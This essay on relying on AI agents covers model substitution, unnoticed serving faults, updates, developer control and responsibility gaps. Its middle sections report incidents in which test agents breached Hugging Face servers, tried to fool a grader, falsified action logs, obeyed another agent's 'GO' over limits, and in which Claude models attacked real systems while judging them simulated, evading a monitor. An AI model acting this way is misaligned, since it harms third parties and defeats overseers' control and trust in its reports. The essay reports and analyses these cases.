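Later audits have looked at less reputable sellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to leading models, often in countries where the developers don't sell it. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers and tested three closely. Of 24 models offered by the three, 11 failed a test that identifies a model by its characteristic answers. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per cent through Google and about 37 per cent through the resellers. The architect can learn little about a well-known firm from these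 figures, but they would matter if her deployer bought its access from such a seller.

A dishonest provider can also swap the model for only some requests, which nobody could detect from a single answer. Substitution is harder to detect because an honest provider's settings also change the answers. *API-TAIL* handles this by running the named model and measuring how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. Different settings make all the answers somewhat more or less surprising, while a substitute model leaves a few that stand out. In 13 of 16 tests, using 200 requests that cost less than 16 US cents, the method detected a provider that substituted one answer in ten at least 69 per cent of the time. It wrongly flagged honest providers at most 6.9 per cent of the time. Adapted versions of Gao and colleagues' test and of the one in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based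 Uniformity Test* (2025) failed altogether to detect substitution of one answer in ten.

But with the settings an ordinary user would have, the new method never detected a provider that answered one request in ten with the previous release of the same model, as served by the model's own developer. When the provider did this for one request in four, the method detected it only 7 per cent of the time. An older version from the same family is a likely substitute for a company to use, and it is also the hardest to detect.

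*API-TAIL* also needs the model's weights, which the developers of most leading models keep secret. An outsider can still use Gao and colleagues' test to compare a closed model's current answers with its earlier ones, if someone saved enough of them. Few users of an email agent will have done that.

### Faults that the company didn't notice

In August and early September 2025 many users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three separate faults that Anthropic found in the way it served the models. The first sent some requests to the wrong servers, and in its worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The second, a wrong setting on some machines, corrupted the output of three models for between several days and a little over a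 week. The third was an accidental fault in a compiler, the kind of program that Thompson had tampered with. For almost two weeks it disrupted how Claude Haiku 3.5 chose among likely words.

Snapshots would have offered little protection, because all three faults were in the systems around the weights. The faults were also hard to diagnose because Anthropic ran Claude on three kinds of hardware and the symptoms differed between them, so users' complaints did not point to a single cause. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), one of the faults lasted from 5 August to 4 September. The company thanked users whose detailed reports had helped it find the bugs, and denied ever lowering quality because of demand. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

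OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding agent that autumn. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) reported no single large cause. The team found that some older hardware performed slightly worse, and that quality fell each time the agent summarised a long conversation to save space. A bug had also made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than one session in 400. To reduce the number of possible causes, the team removed more than 60 internal switches that engineers used to turn changes on and off, and was removing 80 more. Before the investigation, neither staff use of Codex nor the company's main measurements had shown anything wrong.

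Anthropic had trouble again in the spring of 2026, this time with its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes that the company had made on purpose:

- On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long reasoning could make the program seem frozen. It explained this in a message inside the product, and it reversed the change on 7 April after users objected.
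- On 26 March it released software that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, so the agent kept working while losing the record of why it had done things. The company fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited how much the model wrote. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests later found a 3 per cent drop on one measure, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

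None of these three changes altered the model's weights, and none affected firms that built their own products directly on Anthropic's models. The clearing bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Many Anthropic staff were also using a different build of Claude Code from the one customers had. OpenAI had found the same problem at its own company six months earlier. Both companies responded by moving more of their staff to the public versions of their products.

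Anthropic said its users had made it possible to find the faults. One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 of her session files and concluded that Claude had moved from researching a problem first to editing code first. InfoQ (2026) notes that Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her report, though the symptoms largely match. Fortune (2026) reports that when critics accused the company of not being open about the decline, it replied that it had documented the causes in full. It had, and the document is unusually frank, but it appeared seven weeks after the first change, too late to help anyone decide what to check in March.

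Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. Yet it had made medium reasoning the default to gain speed, even though its own tests had shown slightly less intelligent results. The statement is true if "models" means the weights. A customer who cares only about the quality of the work might reasonably have thought it covered the default setting too, so even an honest assurance can cover less than she thinks.

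### Relying on a record or on a maintainer

Someone might rely on an agent without supervising it because of its record, or because she trusts the company to maintain it. Updates like these weaken both reasons.

Suppose the architect has checked 600 messages her agent sent over six months and found no serious mistakes. If the agent has stayed the same and her future messages resemble the past ones, she can be 95 per cent confident that it makes a serious mistake less than once in 200 messages. But if the company replaced the model 40 messages ago and she counts only the new model's work, she can be equally confident only that it makes one less than about once in 14 messages.

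Most updates leave most behaviour unchanged, so throwing away the older evidence is too strict. But how much of it still counts depends on how similar the two versions are at her kind of work, which the company is much better placed to know than she is. If she keeps using her whole record, she is assuming that the company compared the versions on tasks like hers and would have told her if the new one had done worse. If she doesn't know about the update, she is making this assumption without realising it. Either way, her record supports her reliance only if she also trusts the company.

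Proxy trust seems better suited to a product that changes, because it is trust in the people who maintain the product. A hospital patient doesn't rebuild her trust from nothing whenever the hospital buys a new scanner, because she expects the staff to have checked it. This trust can survive any number of updates, but only if the company tests its changes well and tells users about them. OpenAI's tests missed sycophancy, and Anthropic's missed the clearing bug and the harm done by a line in a system prompt. OpenAI chose not to announce the GPT-4o update, and neither company could tell users about faults it had not yet found.

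There is still a good case that updates strengthen proxy trust, because they let a well-meaning company repair its mistakes after a sale, which a rope manufacturer cannot do. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o for everyone within about a day of deciding to, and Anthropic fixed every fault it described. A model that never changed would keep its original defects while attackers found new ways to exploit them.

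The opposing case starts with the fact that updates caused much of the trouble. The sycophancy came from attempts to improve GPT-4o, and the faults in Claude Code came from attempts to make it faster or less wordy. Repair also depends on somebody noticing the fault, and in these cases users' complaints played a large part in revealing the faults. Relying on complaints suits coding agents, whose users are experts and watch them closely. But the architect bought her agent so that she could stop watching it. If an update made it slightly slower to answer clients who complain, she might never report the change, and the company might never know.

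On balance, updates strengthen trust in a maker's willingness to fix problems but weaken the case for leaving an agent unsupervised in the meantime. Notice of updates could improve more easily than foresight or explanation, because developers already know how to announce a deliberate change and can choose to do so. Since OpenAI promised in May 2025 to announce even subtle updates, its users are entitled to expect that notice. On Hawley's account of trust, the company would now let them down if it stopped announcing updates, which would not have been true before the promise.

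An announcement helps the architect only if she can tell from it what to check. A note reading "Improved tone and helpfulness" would not lead her to look at how the agent handles complaints. Her deployer can make better use of the news. It can stay on a snapshot of the old version, run several hundred old tasks through the new one, compare the results, and tell its customers the date of the switch and what it found. Staying on the snapshot delays repairs as well as new faults, and the deployer has to finish its comparison before the developer retires the old version.

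## When agents act beyond their developers' control

A developer that retires an old version of a model is using one of the powers it may keep after release. Four such powers make up control:

- directing the system, which means getting it to do what the developer intends and to stay within set limits
- stopping it while it is running
- correcting it, so that it does not repeat a mistake
- withdrawing it from use altogether

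How much of each a developer keeps depends on where the model runs and what it can act on.

| Power | Hosted model that only answers | Hosted agent with tools | Model whose weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directing | Through training, the system prompt and filters | The same, plus limits on the tools, but seldom step by step | Only through training before publication |
| Stopping | Yes | Yes, but what the agent has already done stands | No |
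| Correcting | Yes, for all users at once | Yes, but harm outside the system may remain | Only by publishing a new version, which people may ignore |
| Withdrawing | Yes | Yes, apart from anything the agent has left elsewhere | No |

If the developer cuts off the architect's agent after twenty of its forty steps, the agent stops at once, but the emails it has already sent stay in her clients' inboxes. If a separate deployer runs the agent, the deployer controls its tools, and the developer sees only the text that passes through the model. The architect can also stop the agent by revoking its access to her account.

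When a developer publishes a model's weights, most of these powers pass to whoever runs a copy. Someone who runs the model on her own computer can switch it off, and nobody else can change it overnight. But she can also train it further, remove the instructions its developer recommended, or use it for something the developer would not have allowed. If another company hosts the model for her, that company holds these powers, so she needs to trust the company as well. The developer's care still matters, but only the care it took before publication.

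Even a company that can stop an agent may do so too late, because somebody there must first notice that it needs stopping.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The models ran on OpenAI's own machines, so OpenAI held all four powers. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

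METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, later spent six days at OpenAI examining what went wrong. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), counts roughly 1,200 agents that found a way to exchange messages through a shared server. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. According to OpenAI, the attacking agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

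The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the published paper about the test and inferred that a grader would check how they got each flag, so hundreds of agents worked on ways to fool the grader. METR concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the grader worked, and less to steal answers.

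OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that the effort did not improve their scores.

OpenAI had lost control of these agents well before it tried to stop them. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. An agent that accepts a stranger's go-ahead in place of its developer's limits would be a poor choice for reading the architect's mail. A few agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. But of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in.

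OpenAI traced part of this behaviour to training. It found that agents had sometimes earned rewards by getting round a restriction when the proper tools were missing or broken, and that such probing had become more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. OpenAI had tried to remove these faulty tasks but missed some. It had also trained its models to cooperate through an official channel, and believes they extended the habit to channels of their own.

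Some agents also falsified the record of their actions. METR found clear evidence of this in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, though every case it found was a small trial. In their reasoning, the agents always named the automatic grader as the target, never a human. This is only partly reassuring, because human investigators have to read the same records.

METR's counts are more reliable than its account of the agents' motives. The transcripts were so long that METR had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of them. METR caught the model making mistakes and could not rule out that the model had also been misleading. OpenAI could remove confidential details from METR's report, but METR said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions.

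### What OpenAI knew and when

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and found cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents in the same cybersecurity test, which were using a shared server to pass messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
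- On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had made that server crash, staff found that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took the server offline and closed the weakness it had found. It resumed the tests on 7 July.

The leaders who handled the July response did not know how significant the message board was. Agents had set up a new one by the end of 8 July, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July without OpenAI noticing.

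Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI-assisted monitoring system spotted the intrusion, which staff then reconstructed from more than 17,000 recorded events. The company shut the agents out on 13 July. Most of them had already stopped early on 12 July, when many ended at the same moment for reasons METR could not establish. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it did not know who was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data.

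OpenAI found the connection on 20 July, after an alert about agents attacking its own systems, and disclosed it on 21 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, strongly believes there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Nothing in the published accounts suggests otherwise. OpenAI's good will did not prevent the breach, just as Cooper's did not prevent the collapse of the Quebec Bridge.

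OpenAI was able to stop the agents once it decided to, but doing so took more than a week. It began ending the tests straight away and had shut down the known work on that family of models by 23 July. On 29 July it found one more version still in use. It also had to delete 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and rebuild part of its computing system. Withdrawing a model does not remove what its agents have left on other machines, and agents running on a different model had meanwhile used material left by the earlier ones to regain administrator access.

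OpenAI accepts that it should have acted sooner on some of the early signs. It has since set clearer rules about who can stop a run. For the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also calculates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This earlier alert would have helped only if the team had responded differently from the staff who handled the alert on 27 June.

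Much of this was ordinary mismanagement. One team knew something that another team needed to know, and nobody had settled who should stop a run. A better-organised company could have ended the test in June. The delay is evidence against OpenAI's competence at the time, but only weak evidence that competent developers cannot control their agents. The failure to direct the agents is stronger evidence that they cannot, because OpenAI had unintentionally taught its models to look for ways round restrictions while trying to prevent them from doing so.

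### The four Claude incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reported three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. Anthropic added a fourth in September. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access.

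- In January an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its practice target unreachable. It tried to abandon the exercise, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented it. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, and it also broke into a machine belonging to somebody else.
- Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one it was supposed to attack. It downloaded data about the company's users and deleted an account.
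- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside systems installed it in less than an hour, and Claude used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into one company's system, concluded that the system was real, and stopped.

Anthropic said in July that most of this happened because Claude mistook real systems for part of a simulation. Claude had been told it was in a sealed exercise. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' conduct fits what their developers intend.

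By September it had changed its mind, partly because of experiments in which it restarted the models at points in the original runs and changed the evidence they saw. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it mistook the internet for a simulation, stronger signs that the internet was real should have stopped it. Those signs made no meaningful difference until they were unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer output without the earlier history were also much more likely to judge that it came from a real system.

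In its reasoning, Opus 4.7 described the company as real, so it did not have the mistaken belief, but it assumed the company was part of the exercise. In reruns it approached the real site about 69 per cent of the time. The figure was 67 per cent when a record showing a long-established business was added. A notice forbidding access cut it to 23 per cent, mostly harmless browsing, and a firm instruction from the user cut it to zero. The model usually respected stated limits but hardly ever asked whether there were any.

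The most encouraging part of the July announcement was that the research model stopped on its own, but when Anthropic restarted it from the same point, it stopped in only about one run in eighteen.

Anthropic now judges that the models' behaviour was misaligned in two ways. The models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and they were reckless about harm while pursuing a narrow task. Anthropic also admits that in July it relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. The company is judging its own products, but this judgement is harsher than its first, and it has arranged for METR to investigate independently.

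Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything in these cases, no coordination between copies of Claude and no goal beyond the exercise. Anyone reading the transcripts at the time could have seen what was happening and ended the run, but nobody at Anthropic identified the January incident until August. Automatic monitoring might not have been enough either. When Anthropic tried one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of them.

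### The developer's error and the model's conduct

The misconfiguration was a human error. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment, when it needed several. This explains how Claude reached the internet, but not why it continued after signs appeared that the systems were real.

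In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so an accidental connection was not to blame. In the other cases, falsely telling a model that it had no internet access probably did make matters worse, and Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead.

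In the Opus 4.6 incident, unlike the others, the model tried to stop, but the developer's software prevented it from doing so. Anthropic is therefore less worried about this incident, although the model never questioned whether it had permission to attack the systems it found. Agents need a working way to give up on a task, and developers are responsible for providing one.

The developer's choices also partly shaped this conduct. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and on these it earned a reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version because staff found it much more usable and safety tests showed only a small difference. The company now calls this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour. In a later experiment, it gave a half-trained copy of Mythos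 5 more training on such impossible tasks. The resulting model averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

This is direct evidence that a developer's care can affect how a model behaves, which proxy trust requires. It also shows how little the developer understood when it made the choice. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely, and it still has not found a single cause for it.

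Developers have partly corrected this behaviour. Anthropic ran each model 150 times through a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1, which are both newer. The program running the exercise actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised these rates. The newer models did harm only when their reasoning correctly described the setting as fake.

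### Agents run by other people

OpenAI and Anthropic were each running their own models, but many agents have no single company behind them. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain the library, rejected it because, according to PC Gamer, the task was open only to human contributors. A post then appeared on the agent's website attacking Shambaugh by name and accusing him of "gatekeeping".

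Willison (2026) identified the agent's software as OpenClaw, which people can run themselves and connect to a model of their choice. The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* reports that the agent also looked into Shambaugh's background and that he believed it had acted on its own. 404 Media is more cautious, calling it an "alleged AI agent" and noting that much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for such agents, had come from people pretending to be AI. A person might have told the agent to write the post, or given it instructions that made such a post likely.

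Even if the agent did act alone, at least three parties could have influenced it. The operator set it up, chose its instructions, and could switch it off or delete the post. OpenClaw's developers could add an approval step before publication, but they could not force operators to keep it. The model's developer could train the model not to attack people. If it hosted the model, it could also cut off the operator's account once it knew which account that was, but it could not cut off an operator who ran the model from public weights.

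Someone deciding whether to rely on an agent like this should therefore think mainly about the operator, who has the most direct power to instruct and stop it. Trusting the model's developer gives little reason to trust an unknown person's instructions. The architect has less of a problem, because she knows which firm sells her email agent and has a contract with it. She can ask the firm whether it can stop the agent at any hour, and whether it or the developer would notice a problem first.

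Shambaugh had no such opportunity. He had not chosen to rely on the agent, just as Hugging Face had not chosen to take part in OpenAI's test. Trust in a developer may give a user a reason to accept a risk, but it gives none to people who bear the risk without agreeing to it.

### What the tests say about products

OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that their customers are unlikely to see anything like these incidents. The models were attacking software because the exercises required it, and they were running without the products' safeguards. Many of OpenAI's agents also had impossible tasks and could use far more computation than a customer's agent can.

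The companies have evidence for this argument. When OpenAI repeated its test with the instructions and surrounding software of its products, the models' tendency to attack outside systems fell, in some cases more than a hundredfold. Anthropic found that the filters it uses to block cyberattacks would have stopped all three incidents it studied closely. None of its released models attacked Hugging Face in a simplified simulation of OpenAI's incident, though a version it had deliberately trained on flawed tasks did so in 38 per cent of runs.

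These are good reasons to think that an ordinary customer's agent will not hack anyone, but weaker reasons to think it will not be reckless in other ways. The filters detect cyberattacks, so they would not catch an email agent that persuades itself to send a confidential drawing. Anthropic also has a more general check that reviews an agent's actions before they happen. It would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the research model's, possibly because that run looked so much like a normal exercise.

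The behaviour also appears outside hacking exercises. Anthropic gave its models simulated tasks in ordinary software and data engineering that they could not finish without crossing a boundary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70 per cent of runs, Mythos 5 in 59 per cent, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none. Tasks that nobody can complete within the rules are common in office work. The architect might ask her agent to move Thursday's meetings when one client has locked his calendar, and she would want it to report the problem and leave the calendar alone.

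A hundredfold reduction can also leave considerable risk if enough people use a product. Suppose, for illustration, that unprotected agents overstep their limits in 20 of every 100 impossible tasks. With the safeguards, they would do so in one of every 500, or 2,000 times in a million such tasks. None of the published figures gives the real rate. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often the conditions behind its simulated failures arise in actual use.

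The companies' argument also depends on their hosting the model. OpenAI achieved its reduction with instructions and software around the model, and Anthropic's filters are also separate from the weights. Someone who downloads a model with public weights gets no such protections unless she builds them herself, so she may normally run the model unprotected, as in the tests. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

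For hosted products, the incidents give the architect more reason to expect a conscientious developer to stop and correct an agent than to prevent its first mistake. Trust in the developer is therefore a better basis for letting the agent do things she can undo than things she can't. If the agent moves the wrong appointment, she can move it back the next morning, but she cannot recall a drawing that a competitor has already opened.

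## Whether developers can answer for what they did not foresee

Once a competitor has opened the drawing, the architect can only ask for an explanation and compensation, and she needs somebody to ask. Suppose she asks the company that makes her agent, and its staff reply truthfully that they tested the agent carefully and never imagined it would do such a thing. She then has to decide whether this excuses them.

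Her decision affects whether she ever trusted the company in the full sense. Trust includes an expectation about what the other party ought to do, so it requires a party that could breach that expectation. The agent can't, because it has no duties. If the company can't either, because nobody can fairly hold it to account for conduct it didn't foresee, then she was only hoping that some software would behave well. Here, a party is answerable if others can rightly ask it to justify what a system did and to remedy the harm.

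### Betrayed or disappointed

Hawley's account of broken trust is more useful here than Duenser and Douglas's (2023), because it ties the complaint to a commitment that the other party failed to meet. In *Who to Trust, How and Why*, Duenser and Douglas call any failure to act as expected or as promised a betrayal of trust. Taken literally, this covers a friend who misses dinner because a lorry hit her car, which most people would call bad luck.

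The company may have committed only to being careful, such as by testing the agent thoroughly, warning of dangers it knows about and stopping the agent if it misbehaves. If the company did all this and the agent still sent the drawing to a competitor, the architect has reason to be disappointed, but no one has let her down. She would have a grievance if the company had seen the agent do this in testing and kept quiet.

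A company can also commit itself to an outcome, which makes foresight much less important. A roofer who guarantees his work for ten years has to repair a leak even if no inspection could have revealed its cause. A leak wouldn't mean he had betrayed his customer, but refusing to repair it would. Similarly, a company that had promised to make good any loss its agent caused could still keep its word to the architect after a failure nobody foresaw.

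### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody would be responsible for some of the things learning machines did. Johnson's *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2014) and Champagne's *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* discuss his argument.

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person had enough control over it.
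2. Having that control requires being able to predict what the machine will do.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it operates, so its maker and its operator cannot predict its behaviour.
4. The maker and the operator therefore lack the control that responsibility requires.
5. The machine can't be responsible either, because blame and punishment mean nothing to it.
6. For a growing class of actions, then, nobody is responsible.

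Matthias called this the responsibility gap. One of his examples was a lift system that learns to shorten waiting times. Its manufacturer might be able to prove that the system would eventually settle on an optimal pattern, but could not predict what it would do in a given situation. Matthias thought people were unlikely to give up such machines. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007 and concluded that using them was unethical because no human could be responsible for what they did.

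The lift example also shows a weakness in the second step, because makers can control some outcomes without predicting the behaviour that leads to them. A manufacturer that can't predict which passenger will have a long wait can still add a rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes. Likewise, a confirmation step in the architect's email program lets her block a misdirected drawing whatever the model produces. But somebody has to think of the outcome first, so this doesn't help with failures of a kind nobody has imagined.

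The third step needs updating. The weights of the architect's model normally stay fixed while it reads her email, although the agent may keep notes that affect what it does later. The argument still holds because the developer's staff can't predict much of the behaviour that training produces, but a gap can now arise without the machine rewriting itself.

### Whether responsibility needs control

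Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *The ethics of designing artificial agents*, asked whether an agent that changes its own program could become so autonomous that its designer was no longer responsible for it. They imagined an agent controlled by a table that the designer can see but a user can't. They argued that the designer is fully responsible for what the agent does if it can't alter the table, and still has strong responsibility even if the agent can alter the whole table, learn and form intentions.

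The architect's model has fixed weights, so it is closer to the agent that cannot alter its table. But a developer can't read the model's table in any useful sense. A table with a row for every possible message of 1,000 words, using a vocabulary of 10,000, would need 10^4000 rows. The developer produced all of this behaviour through training but has seen almost none of it. Having produced it, the developer is much more closely connected to the model's behaviour than anyone else is, but Matthias could reply that producing behaviour is different from controlling it.

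Other critics reject the first step, that responsibility requires control. Johnson describes a 2008 paper in which Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini point out that people already assign responsibility without it. For example, the law makes some companies pay for harm they could not have prevented, and employers often have to pay for damage their staff cause at work. Another group, led by Michael Nagenborg, argued that being an engineer includes answering for dangerous products, even those the engineer could not control.

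These practices show that somebody can owe compensation without having done anything wrong, but not that such a person deserves blame. When a delivery driver dents a parked car, his employer pays for the repair, and nobody thinks worse of the employer for it. Matthias's first step is plausible for blame but much less so for the duties to explain and to compensate, which make up answerability. Somebody can therefore be answerable for a harm even when nobody is to blame for it.

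Champagne defends the gap by defining autonomy very strictly. If a truly autonomous robot spontaneously murdered people, he argues, it would not matter whether Boston Dynamics, the Taliban or Disney had built it, and even a company run by saints would have no say in what it did. In the earlier calculation, T, the difference a good developer makes, would then be zero. But developers do have a say in what current models do, as Anthropic's retraining of Mythos 5 showed. Champagne accepts that a robot is not truly autonomous if its manufacturer had some input into the particular deed. On that definition, his gap probably doesn't apply to any agent the architect could buy.

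### Deciding who will answer

Johnson argues that whether a responsibility gap ever opens depends on human choices. People would have to decide to build and use machines that nobody can understand or control, and then separately accept that nobody is responsible for what those machines do. Even if they made the first decision, the technology would not force them to make the second.

She borrows Mark Bovens's idea of accountability, in which one party is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to others, who can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. This obligation rests on shared expectations, so people can extend it to a new technology. Several parties can each owe an account of their own contribution. For example, the architect might ask the developer about the training and the deployer about the missing confirmation step.

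Johnson was writing about future machines. Companies have since released models that they can only partly explain, so people have gone a good way towards making the first decision, but they have not made the second. After the attack on Hugging Face, for instance, a coalition of US state attorneys general demanded more openness from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

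Johnson shows that people can close the gap, but not whether they can do so fairly. A society could agree to blame developers for everything their models do, but this might be unjust to a careful developer. The developer's consent would remove much of the unfairness. According to Champagne, he and Ryan Tonkens have proposed that a person can voluntarily accept blame for a robot's acts in advance, and Maximilian Kiener has argued that a person can also do so afterwards.

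A company that accepts responsibility in advance is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust than one that accepts it after harm occurs. The architect gets a commitment before she hands over her inbox, and the company has a reason to be careful before release. A company that waits until afterwards has the least incentive to accept responsibility when the harm is greatest. In either case, the company can decline. The architect could then choose another product, but those in Hugging Face's position have no such choice, so a voluntary system would leave them unprotected.

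Others worry that the way people talk about AI helps developers avoid answering for it. Ryan made this complaint about the phrase "trustworthy AI". Duenser and Douglas warn more generally that treating an AI system as morally responsible obscures its makers' responsibilities and may let them deny those responsibilities. In their view, the system may cause a harm, but its developers are ethically responsible for it. This is a good reason to speak carefully, but changing how people talk about AI would not help developers predict what it does. The worry therefore does not answer Matthias, who also denied that machines could be responsible.

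### The decision to release

A better reply to Matthias focuses on the developer's decision to release the agent rather than on the agent's act. The developer may be unable to foresee what the agent will do, or even what kind of mistake it will make, but the developer knows this. Releasing the agent with that knowledge is a choice the developer fully controls.

A company can expect surprises from its models even if it cannot predict any particular one. Suppose that each model it releases has a 10 per cent chance of some serious tendency that its tests missed. The company cannot say which model will have one or what it will be. But if it releases 20 such models, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one has such a tendency is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. After the first few surprises, the company has a poor excuse if it says that nobody could have foreseen another.

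Champagne accepts part of this reply. He thinks people can refrain from releasing autonomous robots or demand that those who release them be morally answerable. But he thinks developers can justifiably disclaim responsibility once the robot is in use, because nothing then connects them to its particular decisions. That seems too generous to developers. Someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground doesn't control which child picks it up, but nobody would accept this as a defence.

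But the reply could also make the makers of every new medicine, bridge and kitchen appliance responsible for unforeseen harm, since they know their products might cause some. Champagne discusses Huzeyfe Demirtas's example of a soldier who takes every reasonable precaution before shooting an arrow into a war zone, where it kills someone. Demirtas says the soldier is not responsible for the death. Champagne objects that an arrow has no autonomy, but the example still illustrates that taking a risk is blameworthy only if the risk was unreasonable, given its size, the likely benefits, the safer options available and whether the people exposed to it had agreed.

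A developer can therefore be blameless for an unforeseen harm if it tested the model properly, released it gradually and was ready to withdraw it. If it skipped these precautions, it deserves blame for skipping them, even if it could not have predicted the particular harm they would have prevented. The architect has lost her drawing in both cases, and it would be odd for the developer's conduct to determine whether she has any claim at all.

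### Dangerous animals and escaping water

The law has long dealt with creatures that choose their own movements. Under the traditional common law of England and the United States, someone who keeps a tiger must pay for the injuries it causes, however strong the cage was. Someone who keeps a dog she knows tends to bite must also pay, even if she did not foresee when it would bite, or whom. Lawyers call this strict liability, or liability without fault.

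Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard University have proposed a version of this approach for AI. Farrar (2026) describes in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* how they sort systems by risk and by whether anyone can be held to account for them. A city's advice chatbot is like a Pomeranian, which causes only small harms and has a clear owner. An AI that ranks emergency patients is like a pit bull, which needs closer regulation. Freely copied models that do little damage are like foxes, and dangerous systems that nobody controls or answers for are like wolves.

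Farrar presents the attack on Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario. But OpenAI had trained those agents and was running them on its own machines, so they were more like dangerous dogs that had escaped their owner's yard. An agent whose operator nobody can identify, like the one that attacked Scott Shambaugh, is a better example of an animal without an owner.

The law on animals suits known tendencies that show themselves on unforeseen occasions, but it suits unknown tendencies less well. An owner who knows that her dog bites is strictly liable, meaning liable without fault, if it bites someone, but usually not if a visitor trips over it while it is asleep. By analogy, a developer that knows its model tends to get round restrictions would be strictly liable for a break-in. It would not be strictly liable if the same model turned out to give poisonous recipes, unless the law treated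 the model like a wild animal, whose owner can be strictly liable without knowing that it has a dangerous tendency.

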